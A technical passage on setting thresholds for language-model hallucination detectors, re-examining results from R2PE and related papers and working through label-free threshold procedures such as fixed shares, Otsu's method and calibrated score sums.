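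For the process discernibility score, the higher threshold is 0.4. An answer count of 4.5 rescales to (4.5 − 2.5)/2.5, or 0.8. Averaging this with a neutral chain score of 0 halves it to 0.4. (The paper's appendix leaves out the halving and prints the first step as if it equalled 0.4, but the threshold is correct.)

With this threshold, the software flags an answer when A + S is below 0.8. It now flags even an answer with five matching votes if the chain score is below −0.2. An answer with four votes needs a chain score of at least 0.2 to avoid a flag, and one with three votes needs at least 0.6. A threshold of 4.5 on the answer count is more rigid because it flags every answer with a dissenting vote, however well the reasoning agrees.

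To use these thresholds, the software has to recognise the type of question. Xu and colleagues assigned thresholds by dataset, so they treated the yes/no question about the two directors as free-form, like the rest of its dataset. If the software had classified the question by its wording, the answer count of 4 would have been below the yes/no threshold of 4.5, and the software would have flagged the error without using the reasoning. The insurer's customers will also ask many yes/no questions in free text, and the assistant may reply in full sentences.

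### The case for a universal threshold

Xu and colleagues present the lack of tuning as an advantage. They imagine a user who asks a language model one question and wants to know whether the answer is right. Nobody has labelled data for that question, so the detector needs a threshold that doesn't depend on the task. They accept that tuning the threshold could raise F1, but they want a universal tool and consider it impractical to find the best threshold for each kind of question in advance.

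They also argue that having separate thresholds for yes/no and multiple-choice questions doesn't make the method task-specific, because anyone can identify the format before the model answers, without knowing how often the model gets such questions right.

The argument is strongest for a general assistant, which might get a question about chemistry followed by one about Shakespeare. It is weaker for a developer who knows the task and can choose a threshold to suit it without labels. The insurer, for example, knows that a wrong answer about cover is far worse than an unnecessary check, so it can choose a stricter threshold than a majority.

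The choice of 4.5 also relied partly on labels. Xu and colleagues compared thresholds of 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 on three labelled datasets with two, three and four possible answers, and 4.5 did best on all of them. The format of the questions is the reason for raising the threshold, but the evidence for raising it as far as 4.5 comes from labelled answers on other tasks.

### The same reasoning with entropy

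Entropy over meanings has no obvious midpoint, so a developer might try to translate the majority rule into an entropy threshold. High entropy means risk, and the unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. Five samples can split by meaning in only seven ways, counted by the sizes of the groups.

| Split of five samples | Entropy in nats | Entropy as a share of the maximum | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
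| 5 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 4-1 | 0.50 | 0.31 | yes |
| 3-2 | 0.67 | 0.42 | yes |
| 3-1-1 | 0.95 | 0.59 | yes |
| 2-2-1 | 1.05 | 0.66 | no |
| 2-1-1-1 | 1.33 | 0.83 | no |
| 1-1-1-1-1 | 1.61 | 1 | no |

A cut at 1.0 nats falls between 3-1-1 and 2-2-1, so it flags exactly the answers that have no majority. Like the majority rule, it never flags a yes/no question, because the highest possible entropy there is 0.67. To flag a 3-2 split, the developer would need a cut between 0.50 and 0.67. Flagging every answer with a dissenting vote, as Xu and colleagues do with their cut of 4.5, would require an entropy cut between 0 and 0.50.

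The match with the majority rule is a coincidence of having five samples. With ten, a 6-1-1-1-1 split has a clear majority but an entropy of 1.23, so a cut at 1.0 would flag it. No other cut would match the majority rule either, because a 4-4-2 split has no majority but an entropy of only 1.05, and any cut low enough to flag it would also flag the 6-1-1-1-1 split. Entropy depends on the sizes of all the groups, while the majority rule depends only on the largest. A developer who doubles the number of samples to reduce noise would have to work out the threshold again.

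Another option is to set the threshold at a fraction of the score's maximum. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, using 706 questions about medical images. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each question 15 times and set aside questions with high entropy. With base-10 logarithms, the maximum entropy was log 15, or 1.18, and they tried thresholds of 0.6 and 0.3, about half and a quarter of it. The 0.3 threshold left 334 questions for GPT-4o, and its accuracy on them was 76.3%, compared with 51.7% on all 706.

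The counts and accuracies that they report for GPT-4o on their two datasets are enough to calculate the other measures.

| Flag entropies above | Answers flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (half the maximum) | 207 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0.3 (a quarter of the maximum) | 372 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| no threshold (everything) | 706 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.65 |

A threshold at a quarter of the maximum score worked fairly well, while one at half the maximum had a lower F1 than flagging everything. A developer could not have determined from the meaning of the score which fraction to choose.

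The number of possible answers also limits how high the entropy can go. With 15 samples and four options, the most even split is 4-4-4-3, which gives a maximum entropy of 0.599. A threshold of 0.6 therefore can't flag a question with four or fewer possible answers. This may partly explain why Wienholt and colleagues, using 0.6, set aside none of the 125 questions about the type of scan for either model, although GPT-4o got 18% of them wrong and GPT-4.1 got 17% wrong.

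The stricter cut didn't always help. On questions about abnormalities, low entropy didn't indicate a correct answer. GPT-4.1 got 12.8% of the 125 questions right overall. A cut of 0.3 kept 31 of them, and only three of those answers (9.7%) were right.

Entropy can be higher for correct answers than for hallucinated ones. *HalluScan* found a slight difference in this direction across 600 answers from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. These small models tended to converge on common misconceptions but phrased correct answers in more varied ways. The benchmark reversed the score before comparing it with other methods, which was possible only because the answers had labels. Without labels, a developer who relied on the usual meaning of entropy would have flagged the wrong end of the scale, whatever the threshold. The effect was small and may not occur in larger models.

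### What a default of 0.5 assumes

Many detectors return a number from 0 to 1, and 0.5 is the natural default threshold. It is the best threshold if the score is calibrated and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. With an uncalibrated score, it can fail badly. For example, a threshold of 0.5 on the self-consistency scores in *HalluScan* would have missed most of the errors.

Some software rescales very different scores to the same range. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, convert each of their scores to a confidence between 0 and 1, where a low score means higher risk. This makes the scores easier to combine, but 0.5 means something different for each score.

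| Confidence score | What 0.5 means |
|---|---|
| Exact matches | half of the other samples match the answer |
| Entropy over meanings, rescaled | with 16 responses, as much spread as four equally common meanings |
| Cosine similarity between samples, rescaled | an average cosine of 0 |
| Token probability, adjusted for length | a typical token had a probability of 0.5 |
| Verdict of a model acting as judge | "I am not sure" |

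A threshold of 0.5 would be very lenient for cosine similarity, which compares texts as lists of numbers. A cosine of 0 means that two texts have almost nothing in common, and answers to the same question will rarely be that different. For token probability, the result depends on whether the score is adjusted for length. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have an adjusted score of 0.9, which passes easily, but their joint probability is 0.35, which would be flagged.

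The judge's verdict is the only score in the table where 0.5 means uncertainty by definition, because the developers assigned that number to "I am not sure". Bouchard and Chauhan flag an answer if its confidence is strictly below the threshold, so a threshold of 0.5 accepts every answer that the judge is unsure about. Their software package, described in *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025), also offers a judge that can answer only "correct" or "incorrect", and with that judge every threshold between 0 and 1 gives the same flags.

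Bouchard and Chauhan write that the choice of threshold depends on the score, the dataset and the relative harm of false positives and false negatives, and they don't recommend 0.5 as a general threshold. In their own tests, they tuned thresholds for F1 on labelled answers.

Training can also shift the meaning of 0.5. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that gives each token a score from 0 to 1, where high scores mean risk. They used a threshold of 0.5 for every model, which they describe as consistent and fair. That is a good reason to use one threshold when comparing models, but it doesn't show that 0.5 is the right threshold for a product.

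Hallucinated tokens were rare in their training data, so Min and colleagues gave them more weight. They weighted hallucinated tokens by the share of tokens that were sound, and sound tokens by the share that were hallucinated. Suppose the share of hallucinated tokens is q, and a particular token has a chance p of being hallucinated. With these weights, the score that fits the training data best is:

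score = (1−q)p / ((1−q)p + q(1−p))

The score equals 0.5 when p = q. If 5% of tokens are hallucinated, a perfectly trained detector would score a token with a 5% chance of being hallucinated at 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 would then separate tokens riskier than average from the rest, and many of the tokens it flagged would probably not be hallucinated.

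## How one fixed threshold performed on 45 combinations of model and task

Xu and colleagues tested their fixed thresholds on R2PE, a benchmark they built from language models' answers to questions in eight datasets, with each answer marked right or wrong. GSM8K and MATH contain maths problems, and StrategyQA has yes/no questions that need common sense. The questions in Play are about whether the same character speaks two lines in a Shakespeare passage. Physics is multiple choice, FEVER tests fact-checking, and HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihop have questions that require combining several facts. Each model answered every question five times, and the majority answer counted as right only if it matched the key exactly.

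Xu and colleagues planned to run six models on all eight datasets. GPT-3.5-turbo kept replying that it lacked the information for HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihop, so they used GPT-4 for those two. They also dropped mistral-medium from three datasets because its output was unusable. That left 45 subsets, each with one model's answers to one dataset. They report 38,369 answers, of which 18,135 are wrong, although their counts for the individual subsets add up to 38,669 and 18,359.

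OpenAI retired one of R2PE's models, text-davinci-003, in January 2024, and the others are far behind current models. Nearly half the answers in R2PE are wrong, partly because the FEVER and HotpotQA questions come from sets that earlier researchers had balanced so that a model got about half of them right.

### Results at the fixed thresholds

On open questions, the software flags plain agreement (the number of matching answers) below 2.5 and process scores below 0. On yes/no and multiple-choice questions, it flags plain agreement below 4.5 and process scores below 0.4.

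Xu and colleagues report that, at these cuts, the process score's F1 averaged 5.1 points higher than plain agreement's, on a scale from 0 to 100. Recall was 15.7 points higher and precision 5.7 points lower. However, the 45 F1 differences in their results average 4.9 points. The discrepancy comes from 2WikiMultihop, where the five differences average 8.2 points, not the 9.8 given in the paper.

The results for text-davinci-003 on GSM8K illustrate this kind of gain. The model got 510 of 1,319 problems wrong, and we can calculate the number of flagged answers from this error count and the reported precision and recall.

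| Rule | Answers flagged | Wrong answers caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement below 2.5 | 391 | 300 | 91 | 76.7 | 58.8 | 66.6 |
| Process score below 0 | 682 | 413 | 269 | 60.6 | 81.0 | 69.3 |
| Flag everything | 1,319 | 510 | 809 | 38.7 | 100 | 55.8 |

The process score caught 113 more wrong answers and raised 178 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a miss is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Flagging everything would catch the remaining 97 wrong answers but raise 540 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 5.6 times as bad. The process score is the best of the three rules only between these two ratios. The travel insurer, for whom a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, would do best to check every answer.

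Xu and colleagues argue that recall matters more when catching every wrong answer is the priority. That is reasonable, but prioritising recall also favours flagging everything. The process score flagged 291 more answers than plain agreement here, so part of its higher recall may come from a looser threshold rather than a better ranking.

### Compared with flagging everything

Xu and colleagues give the number of wrong answers in each subset but not the F1 from flagging everything, so the next table includes this baseline, calculated from their counts. The F1 columns are averages over the models. The last column is the number of subsets where flagging everything had a higher F1 than the process score.

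| Dataset | Error rates | F1, flag everything | F1, plain agreement | F1, process score | Baseline higher than process score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 17–39% | 40.3 | 54.0 | 58.2 | 0 of 6 |
| MATH | 38–83% | 79.5 | 77.5 | 81.0 | 5 of 6 |
| StrategyQA | 37–55% | 62.5 | 54.3 | 58.8 | 4 of 6 |
| Play | 39–63% | 63.6 | 56.9 | 59.3 | 6 of 6 |
| Physics | 22–84% | 57.2 | 58.1 | 64.6 | 1 of 6 |
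| FEVER | 43–57% | 64.3 | 56.8 | 60.5 | 3 of 5 |
| HotpotQA | 57–71% | 78.7 | 72.8 | 79.8 | 1 of 5 |
| 2WikiMultihop | 40–63% | 71.7 | 62.8 | 71.0 | 3 of 5 |

Flagging everything had a higher F1 than the process score in 23 of the 45 subsets, and than plain agreement in 33. Averaged over all 45, F1 was 64.3 for flagging everything, 61.5 for plain agreement and 66.4 for the process score. The process score's lead over plain agreement (4.9 points) was more than twice its lead over flagging everything (2.1 points), which requires no detector.

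The count of 23 could easily change, because the process score and the baseline are less than half a point apart in five subsets. The number of wrong answers listed for FEVER with Gemini Pro also seems to be an error. The paper lists 449, but the precision and recall it reports for that subset fit 498. With 498, the baseline would rise from 62.0 to 66.5, and flagging everything would win in 24 subsets.

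The error rate explains much of the pattern. The process score beat the baseline in all 11 subsets with an error rate below 39%, but in only 11 of the other 34. When most answers are wrong, the baseline is high, and each wrong answer left unflagged lowers a detector's score relative to it.

The benchmark's largest gain over plain agreement was on Physics with Gemini Pro, where 84% of the answers were wrong. The process score raised F1 from 65.9 to 88.4 by flagging 207 of the 227 answers. Flagging all 227 would have given an F1 of 91.4.

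A score can be informative even when its F1 is below the baseline. On MATH, text-davinci-003 got 827 of 998 problems wrong. The process score flagged 779 answers, of which 89% were wrong, and left 219 unflagged, of which 60% were wrong. Because the flagged answers were wrong more often, the score would help a reviewer with limited time. But its F1 was 86.6, compared with 90.6 for flagging everything, because the threshold left so many wrong answers unflagged.

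On Play, the score itself is weak, and flagged answers were about as likely to be wrong as answers overall. The process score flagged 825 of text-davinci-003's 1,000 answers, and 41.6% of the flagged answers were wrong, compared with 40.9% of all answers. For the other five models, precision was at most 0.9 points above the error rate, and for two of those five it was below.

Threshold-free measures help separate these two problems. In the 2025 conference version of the paper, Xu and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), which summarises precision across all thresholds. A random ranking has an AUC-PR about equal to the error rate. The process score's AUC-PR was above the error rate in 44 of the 45 subsets, and above that of plain agreement in 41. The average gain over plain agreement was about 3 points.

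The process score ranks answers better than chance almost everywhere, and usually better than plain agreement does. With the best threshold for each subset, its F1 could never be lower than the F1 from flagging everything, because one of the available thresholds does exactly that. The 23 losses to this baseline are therefore stronger evidence against the fixed thresholds than against the score.

The size of the advantage still varies a lot. On GSM8K, AUC-PR averaged 61 with an average error rate of 26%, so the scores contain plenty of information for setting a threshold. On Play, AUC-PR averaged 53 with an error rate of 47%, so tuning the threshold on labelled answers would probably gain little over flagging everything.

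The AUC-PR results also include two other detectors that compare samples, SelfCheckGPT and HaloCheck. Their figures are identical for Play and Physics, and again for HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihop. Different questions are very unlikely to produce the same results to two decimals for every model, so these comparisons are unreliable.

Comparing methods with a trivial baseline can be informative in related work too. *ProcessBench* is a later set of 3,400 maths solutions in which human experts marked the first wrong step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compared methods for finding that step with a baseline that uses only the step's position. Two language models acting as judges beat the baseline on all four parts of the benchmark. A text-based method that needs no labels beat it only on GSM8K, by 2.7 percentage points, and did slightly worse on the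 other three parts.

### Checking the precision and recall figures

F1 is calculated from precision and recall, so readers can check the reported results against each other. The GSM8K results are consistent, but a few others are not. On FEVER with Mixtral, plain agreement had a precision of 60.5 and a recall of 71.2, which give an F1 of 65.4, but the paper reports 64.6. With the corrected figure, the process score's advantage in that subset shrinks from 1.1 points to 0.3.

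Some HotpotQA results are also inconsistent. With Mixtral, plain agreement's recall of 76.38 means it caught 152 of the 199 wrong answers, but no whole number of flagged answers would then give the reported F1 of 74.24. That F1 may be a copying error, because another table reports 74.24 for the reasoning part of the process score used alone.

These errors are too small to change the overall results. They matter most when a developer works out costs for one subset, as in the GSM8K example. The developer should first check that the subset's figures agree with each other.

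### Moving the threshold

The next table gives the test results on which Xu and colleagues based their cut of 4.5, and two comparisons from the rest of the paper's data. All the figures are for GPT-3.5-turbo.

| Dataset | Cut of 2.5 | Cut of 3.5 | Cut of 4.5 | Plain agreement at 4.5, main results | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 8.9 | 44.9 | 57.5 | 54.3 | 57.0 |
| FEVER | 6.5 | 35.4 | 53.0 | 49.1 | 61.2 |
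| Physics | 8.1 | 40.0 | 58.7 | 56.5 | 47.1 |

The original table's caption labels the numbers as accuracy, but they must be F1. GPT-3.5-turbo got 60% of the StrategyQA questions right, so a rule that flagged almost nothing would have an accuracy of about 60%, not 8.9%. The figures for a threshold of 4.5 are also in the wrong table. The caption describes thresholds for plain agreement, but these figures exactly match the process score's F1 in the main results on all three datasets.

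Using the figures for plain agreement instead, a cut of 4.5 still beats 3.5 by 9 to 17 points. A cut of 2.5 is nearly useless on these questions, as the earlier reasoning about majorities suggests. The test doesn't show that 4.5 is the best cut, because any cut above 5 would flag every answer, and on StrategyQA and FEVER that gives a higher F1 than plain agreement at 4.5. A cut of 4.5 did better than flagging every answer only on Physics, where fewer answers were wrong.

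Xu and colleagues also departed from their own threshold for the process score in two subsets. It should have been 0.4 in both, but they used 0.3 for Physics with text-davinci-003 and 0.15 for FEVER with Gemini Pro. At 0.4, the process score did worse than plain agreement by 0.8 points on the Physics subset and 0.42 on the FEVER subset. They write in the appendix that they chose the other thresholds mainly for "aesthetic clarity" and that reporting the results at 0.4 would have been the appropriate practice.

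With one fixed threshold, the process score beat plain agreement in 43 subsets rather than all 45. The effect on the average is tiny, and in both exceptions the process score at 0.4 still beats flagging everything, a baseline calculated from the paper's counts. But someone without labels couldn't adjust the threshold for those two subsets, because they would need labels to see that another threshold would look better. The preprint marks the two exceptions in its main results, while the conference version presents the same numbers without marking them.

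### What the reasoning adds

Xu and colleagues tested the parts of the process score separately on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihop. Combining agreement with reasoning gave a higher F1 than reasoning alone in all ten subsets. For text-davinci-003 on HotpotQA, F1 was 72.8 with plain agreement, 82.0 with reasoning alone and 85.7 with both. For GPT-4 on the same dataset, reasoning alone scored lower than plain agreement (60.6 compared with 64.0), but the combination scored 70.3.

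The way the software compares the reasoning also matters. Xu and colleagues replaced their comparison with one from SelfCheckGPT, which uses a different language-inference model and checks a single response against the others. F1 for text-davinci-003 on HotpotQA fell from 85.7 to 45.8. They attribute the drop to losing information from the other pairs of responses. The threshold of 0 may also suit the replacement badly, since they don't mention adjusting it. A developer who replaces one component of a detector can't assume that the old threshold will still work.

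In an error analysis of GPT-4's HotpotQA answers, the process score flagged 68 wrong answers that plain agreement missed. It also flagged 53 correct answers that plain agreement did not, and these false alarms were sorted by cause.

| Cause of the false alarm | Cases |
|---|---|
| The language-inference model made a mistake | 18 |
| The chains contained conflicting information but reached the right answer | 14 |
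| Some chains contained extra, correct information | 14 |
| The chains reached the answer by different routes | 7 |

Only the 18 mistakes made by the language-inference model would clearly disappear with a better model. In the 14 cases with conflicting information, the software correctly detected a contradiction, but it didn't affect the answer. The threshold can't separate these contradictions from ones that do affect the answer.

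The causes are informative, but the totals conflict with the main results. The F1 and recall reported for this subset imply that the process score produced only 13 false alarms, so it can't have produced 53 that plain agreement avoided. The ratio of 68 to 53 is therefore not a reliable estimate of the process score's benefits and drawbacks.

### Using flags to trigger corrections

A flag can also trigger a correction. Xu and colleagues used Zhao and colleagues' verify-and-edit method, but chose which answers to look up and rewrite by process score instead of plain agreement. They tested this on GPT-4's answers to HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihop.

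| Method | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Accuracy on 2WikiMultihop |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer, no correction | 37.7% | 59.9% |
| Correct when plain agreement is low | 49.7% | 60.6% |
| Correct when the process score is low | 52.6% | 63.4% |

The process score added 2.9 percentage points over plain agreement on the set of 308 questions (about 9 questions) and 2.8 points on the set of 1,000 (about 28). On 2WikiMultihop, plain agreement had barely improved on leaving the answers alone, so most of the benefit there came from the process score.

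The F1 and recall for 2WikiMultihop imply that the process score flagged 509 of GPT-4's answers for correction, while plain agreement flagged 288. About 51% of the answers each method flagged were wrong, so the process score found more errors without a higher share of false alarms. But the software had to rewrite 221 more answers to get 28 more right.

Xu and colleagues didn't test rewriting every answer. That comparison would show how much of the gain comes from choosing the right answers to correct and how much from correcting more of them. Zhao and colleagues found that rewriting too many answers reduced accuracy, but the conditions in Xu and colleagues' study were more favourable because the software received the documents that supported the right answer, mixed with irrelevant ones. The researchers could therefore assume near-perfect retrieval.

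A real search is less reliable, which makes false alarms more harmful. If the insurer's assistant correctly says that a policy covers a cancelled ferry, a false alarm could trigger a search that finds last year's terms, and the software might then replace the correct answer with a wrong one.

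## Setting the threshold from unlabelled answers

After a week in use, the travel insurer's assistant might have answered 1,000 questions. The detector's scores for those answers show how many each threshold would flag, but not how many of those flags would be justified. The four procedures in the table replace the missing labels with an assumption.

| Procedure | What it needs besides the scores | What has to be true |
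|---|---|---|
| Flag a fixed share | a limit on how many answers someone can check | wrong answers tend to have the riskiest scores |
| Cut where the scores divide | nothing | the two groups of scores are the wrong and the correct answers |
| Add up the scores as probabilities | nothing | the scores are calibrated on this task |
| Compare with a reference distribution | token probabilities from past answers | past answers are mostly correct |

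Direct evidence on language models is limited. The studies below mostly measure how well a score ranks answers, or use a threshold for something other than flagging errors.

### Flagging a fixed share

The simplest procedure bases the threshold on how many answers a person can review. If the claims specialist has time for 100 of the 1,000 answers, the developer sorts the scores from riskiest to safest and sets the threshold at the 100th. The software then flags each new answer that scores at least that high, so customers don't have to wait for a batch to fill up.

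The share flagged the following week will differ slightly from the intended 10%, even if the questions are similar. The difference is typically about one percentage point for a threshold based on 1,000 answers, and about three for one based on 100. Coarse scores can also make it impossible to flag exactly the intended share, because many answers have the same score. In the invented set of 100 answers, a threshold can flag 12 answers or 26, but not 20, unless the software chooses at random among tied answers.

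A fixed share limits precision and recall, however good the detector is. Let q be the share of answers flagged, π the error rate, and c the share of all answers that are both flagged and wrong. Precision is c/q and recall is c/π. Since c can't be larger than either π or q:

precision ≤ π/q

recall ≤ q/π

F1 is 2c/(q+π), and c can't exceed q or π, so F1 is at most 2 min(q, π)/(q+π). The next table shows these limits for a detector that ranks every wrong answer above every correct one, when the software flags 10% of answers.

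| Error rate | Highest precision | Highest recall | Highest F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.20 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

One way to set the threshold is to flag a fixed fraction q of the answers, starting with those ranked most likely to be wrong. If half the answers are wrong and q is below 0.25, even a perfect ranking has a lower F1 than flagging everything. A developer who can guess the error rate could set q equal to it, which makes precision and recall equal if the guess is right. If the guess is off by a factor of two, F1 can't exceed 0.67.

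Flagging a fixed share q of answers limits the false-alarm rate without labels, provided the detector flags a larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones. This is because q is a weighted average of recall and the false-alarm rate, with weights π and 1−π, where π is the error rate. If recall is the higher of the two, the false-alarm rate must be below q. For such a detector, flagging 10% of answers keeps the false-alarm rate under 10%, whatever the error rate.

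Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, flagged a fixed share of training questions to teach six open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, when not to answer. They ranked the questions by the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's answer, treating lower values as riskier. They then trained the model to reply "I'm not sure" to the riskiest share and to repeat its own answer to the rest. They trained a second version of each model using labels for right and wrong answers instead.

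On 700 new trivia questions, the versions with and without labels did about equally well, and the differences between them were within statistical noise for all six models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the error rate among the questions it answered fell from 44.5% to 16.4% without labels and 14.9% with them. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 66.0% to 18.5% without labels and 21.8% with them.

Asaria and colleagues set the share of questions to decline separately for each model, so that the label-free version answered about as many questions as the version trained on labels. The resulting shares were 62% for Llama-3.1-8B and 91% for Qwen3-4B. The experiment therefore doesn't show how to choose the share without labels.

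Such large shares limit precision, as shown above. Llama-3.1-8B got 44.5% of its answers wrong, so its precision could have been at most 0.72. If its remaining answers were the same as before training, its actual precision was about 0.62 and its recall 0.86. Its F1 was then 0.72, compared with 0.62 for declining everything. For Qwen3-4B, the same calculation gives an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.80 for declining everything, so the ranking added very little at that share.

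Asaria and colleagues also report that 36% of all items were wrong answers that the signal missed because the model was too confident. This figure must come from a setting with far fewer declined questions, because at the matched shares, undetected wrong answers made up at most about 7% of all items. It still shows how many errors a confidence score can miss when the developer can flag only a few answers.

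### Cutting where the scores divide

If wrong answers mostly score high and correct ones mostly score low, the scores will form two groups, and the developer can cut between them. Otsu's method, from image processing, chooses the cut that makes each group as compact as possible. As *ProcSim* (Barbany, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes it, the method sorts the scores, tries the midpoint between each pair of neighbours, and keeps the midpoint with the lowest variance within the two groups, weighted by group size.

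Suppose ten answers have these risk scores:

0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.15, 0.20, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85

The weighted variance is the sum of each score's squared distance from its group's mean, divided by the number of scores. Every cut here splits the same ten scores, so comparing the sums is enough.

| Cut | Sum in the low group | Sum in the high group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.175 | 0.007 | 0.277 | 0.284 |
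| 0.45 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.026 |
| 0.725 | 0.297 | 0.005 | 0.302 |

The cut at 0.45 has by far the lowest total, and most people would draw the line there by eye. At that cut, the software would flag four answers.

Otsu's method works less well when wrong answers are rare. Suppose that of 50 answers, 25 score 0.1, 24 score 0.4, and one scores 0.9, and only the last is wrong. The correct answers might form two groups because some questions can be answered in several valid ways, which raises the score. Otsu's method chooses the threshold with the smallest sum of squared distances from each group's mean. That sum is 0.24 at a threshold of 0.25 and 1.10 at 0.65, so the method chooses 0.25 and flags 25 answers, 24 of them correct. Precision is 0.04 and F1 is 0.08, whereas a threshold of 0.65 would have flagged only the wrong answer and given an F1 of 1.

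This happens because minimising the variance within groups is the same as maximising the product of the two groups' shares and the squared distance between their means. The shares multiply to 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, for an even split, but only 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02, when one group contains one answer in 50. The means must therefore be about 3.6 times as far apart for the uneven split to give as large a product as the even one. Barbany and colleagues' version also requires at least two scores in each group, so it cannot isolate a single wrong answer.

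In the invented set of 100 answers, Otsu's method sets the threshold at 0.4, which flags the same 44 answers as the threshold with the highest F1. But if the error rate fell from 30% to 2% and the score distributions for correct and wrong answers stayed the same, the method would still set the threshold at 0.4. The software would then flag about 30% of all answers, though only 2% were wrong, and its F1 would be 0.10, compared with 0.24 at a threshold of 0.9.

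The largest-gap rule is simpler. The developer sorts the scores and cuts at the biggest jump between neighbours. On the ten scores, it gives the same cut as Otsu's method. On the 50, it finds the right cut because the gap from 0.4 to 0.9 is larger than the gap from 0.1 to 0.4. However, the cut can depend on a single answer, so if one correct answer scored far above all the others, the rule might flag only that one.

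Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Prompt Learning with Few-shot Examples for Answering Objective Questions*, tested the largest-gap rule on the related task of choosing which of a model's own answers to reuse as pseudo-labels, guesses used in place of correct labels when improving a prompt. They scored confidence as the share of five samples that agreed, so a low score means a higher risk of error. They kept answers above the largest gap between scores and never set the threshold below 0.5.

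In 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, the rule most often kept only answers on which all five samples agreed, probably because the agreement scale is coarse. If every level of agreement occurs, the gaps between levels all equal 0.2, and breaking the tie from the top puts the cut at full agreement. Compared with a fixed cut of 0.65, the rule lowered final accuracy by 0.6 percentage points for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.5 for Qwen3-4B.

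Despite those small losses, the rule may work less well for flagging errors, because a pseudo-labelling method can discard many good answers and still have enough left to learn from. At full agreement, Zhang and colleagues kept, on average, only 28% of answers from Llama, the smaller model, and 85% from Qwen, the larger one. If the insurer used the same cutoff, it would flag 72% of Llama's answers and 15% of Qwen's. About 20% of the unflagged Llama answers and 5% of the unflagged Qwen answers would still be wrong.

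A two-part mixture can allow for groups of very different sizes. The software assumes that the scores come from two overlapping bell curves and estimates the centre, width and share of each. It starts with a guess, calculates how likely each score is to belong to the upper curve, refits both curves using those likelihoods, and repeats until the estimates settle. It then flags the answers that more likely belong to the upper curve. That curve's share is an estimate of the error rate.

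The method goes wrong if the real groups aren't bell-shaped. It can fit a separate curve to a long tail of correct answers with moderately high scores. Barbany and colleagues preferred Otsu's method because their scores were skewed. They were looking for mislabelled bird photographs in a training set where half the labels were wrong, a balance that suits Otsu's method. Even then, it found 90% of the mislabelled photographs with one score but only 50% with another.

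*Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (2012) also fits a model to the scores, but uses a few labels. The fitted curves give precision and recall at any threshold, with confidence bounds. Without labels, we cannot confirm that the upper curve represents wrong answers.

### What a split in the entropy separates

A well-known detector uses the same criterion as Otsu's method. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on a model's internal activations to predict whether its answer would have high or low entropy over meanings. A trained probe needs only one answer, instead of the ten samples they used to calculate the entropy itself. To create the training labels, they split the entropies into two groups at the threshold that minimised the sum of squared distances between each entropy and its group's mean.

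This threshold separates high entropy from low entropy, not wrong answers from correct ones. A probe score of 0.8 means an estimated 80% chance that the entropy is high. The developer still has to decide how high that probability must be before the software flags an answer. Kossen and colleagues evaluated the probes by AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a flagging threshold.

One of their tests shows why the two splits can differ. When Llama-2-7B received a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. A developer who recalculated the split on the new answers would get two groups again, even though far fewer answers were wrong. Keeping the old threshold would at least let the number of flags fall.

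The type of question can also create the two groups. The biomedical set had many yes/no questions, which tend to have low entropy. Kossen and colleagues noted that, for a weak model, recognising a yes/no question was enough to predict low entropy well. If the insurer's customers ask a mix of yes/no and open questions, the threshold could separate the two types and flag most of the open ones.

On tasks left out of training, the probes trained without correctness labels had an average AUROC for detecting wrong answers that was 2 to 11 points higher, on a scale of 100, than that of probes trained on correctness.

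### Adding up the scores as probabilities

If the risk scores are calibrated, their sum is the expected number of wrong answers. The same reasoning gives estimates of all three measures for any threshold:

precision ≈ (sum of flagged scores) / (number flagged)

recall ≈ (sum of flagged scores) / (sum of all scores)

F1 ≈ 2 × (sum of flagged scores) / (number flagged + sum of all scores)

*Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) uses this approach to estimate F1 for a classifier of objects in the sky when the true classes are unknown. The method comes from NannyML, an open-source library for monitoring models, and takes calibrated probabilities as input.

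The ten scores from the Otsu example add up to 3.85, and the four answers flagged by a threshold of 0.45 account for 3.10 of that. The estimated precision is 3.10/4, or 0.78, and the estimated recall is 3.10/3.85, or 0.81. The estimated F1 is 6.20/7.85, or 0.79. Also flagging the answer that scored 0.20 would lower the estimated F1 to 0.75, and flagging only the top three would lower it to 0.70. The developer can estimate F1 for every possible threshold this way and keep the one with the highest estimate. The result agrees with the rule Lipton and colleagues proved, since half of 0.79 is about 0.39, which lies between the lowest flagged score and the highest unflagged one.

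Unlike Otsu's method, this procedure can adapt to rare errors. If the scores are calibrated and only 2% of answers are wrong, the scores will average 0.02, and the estimated F1 will reflect this. The developer can also apply the cost rule directly and use the sums to predict how many false alarms the specialist will face.

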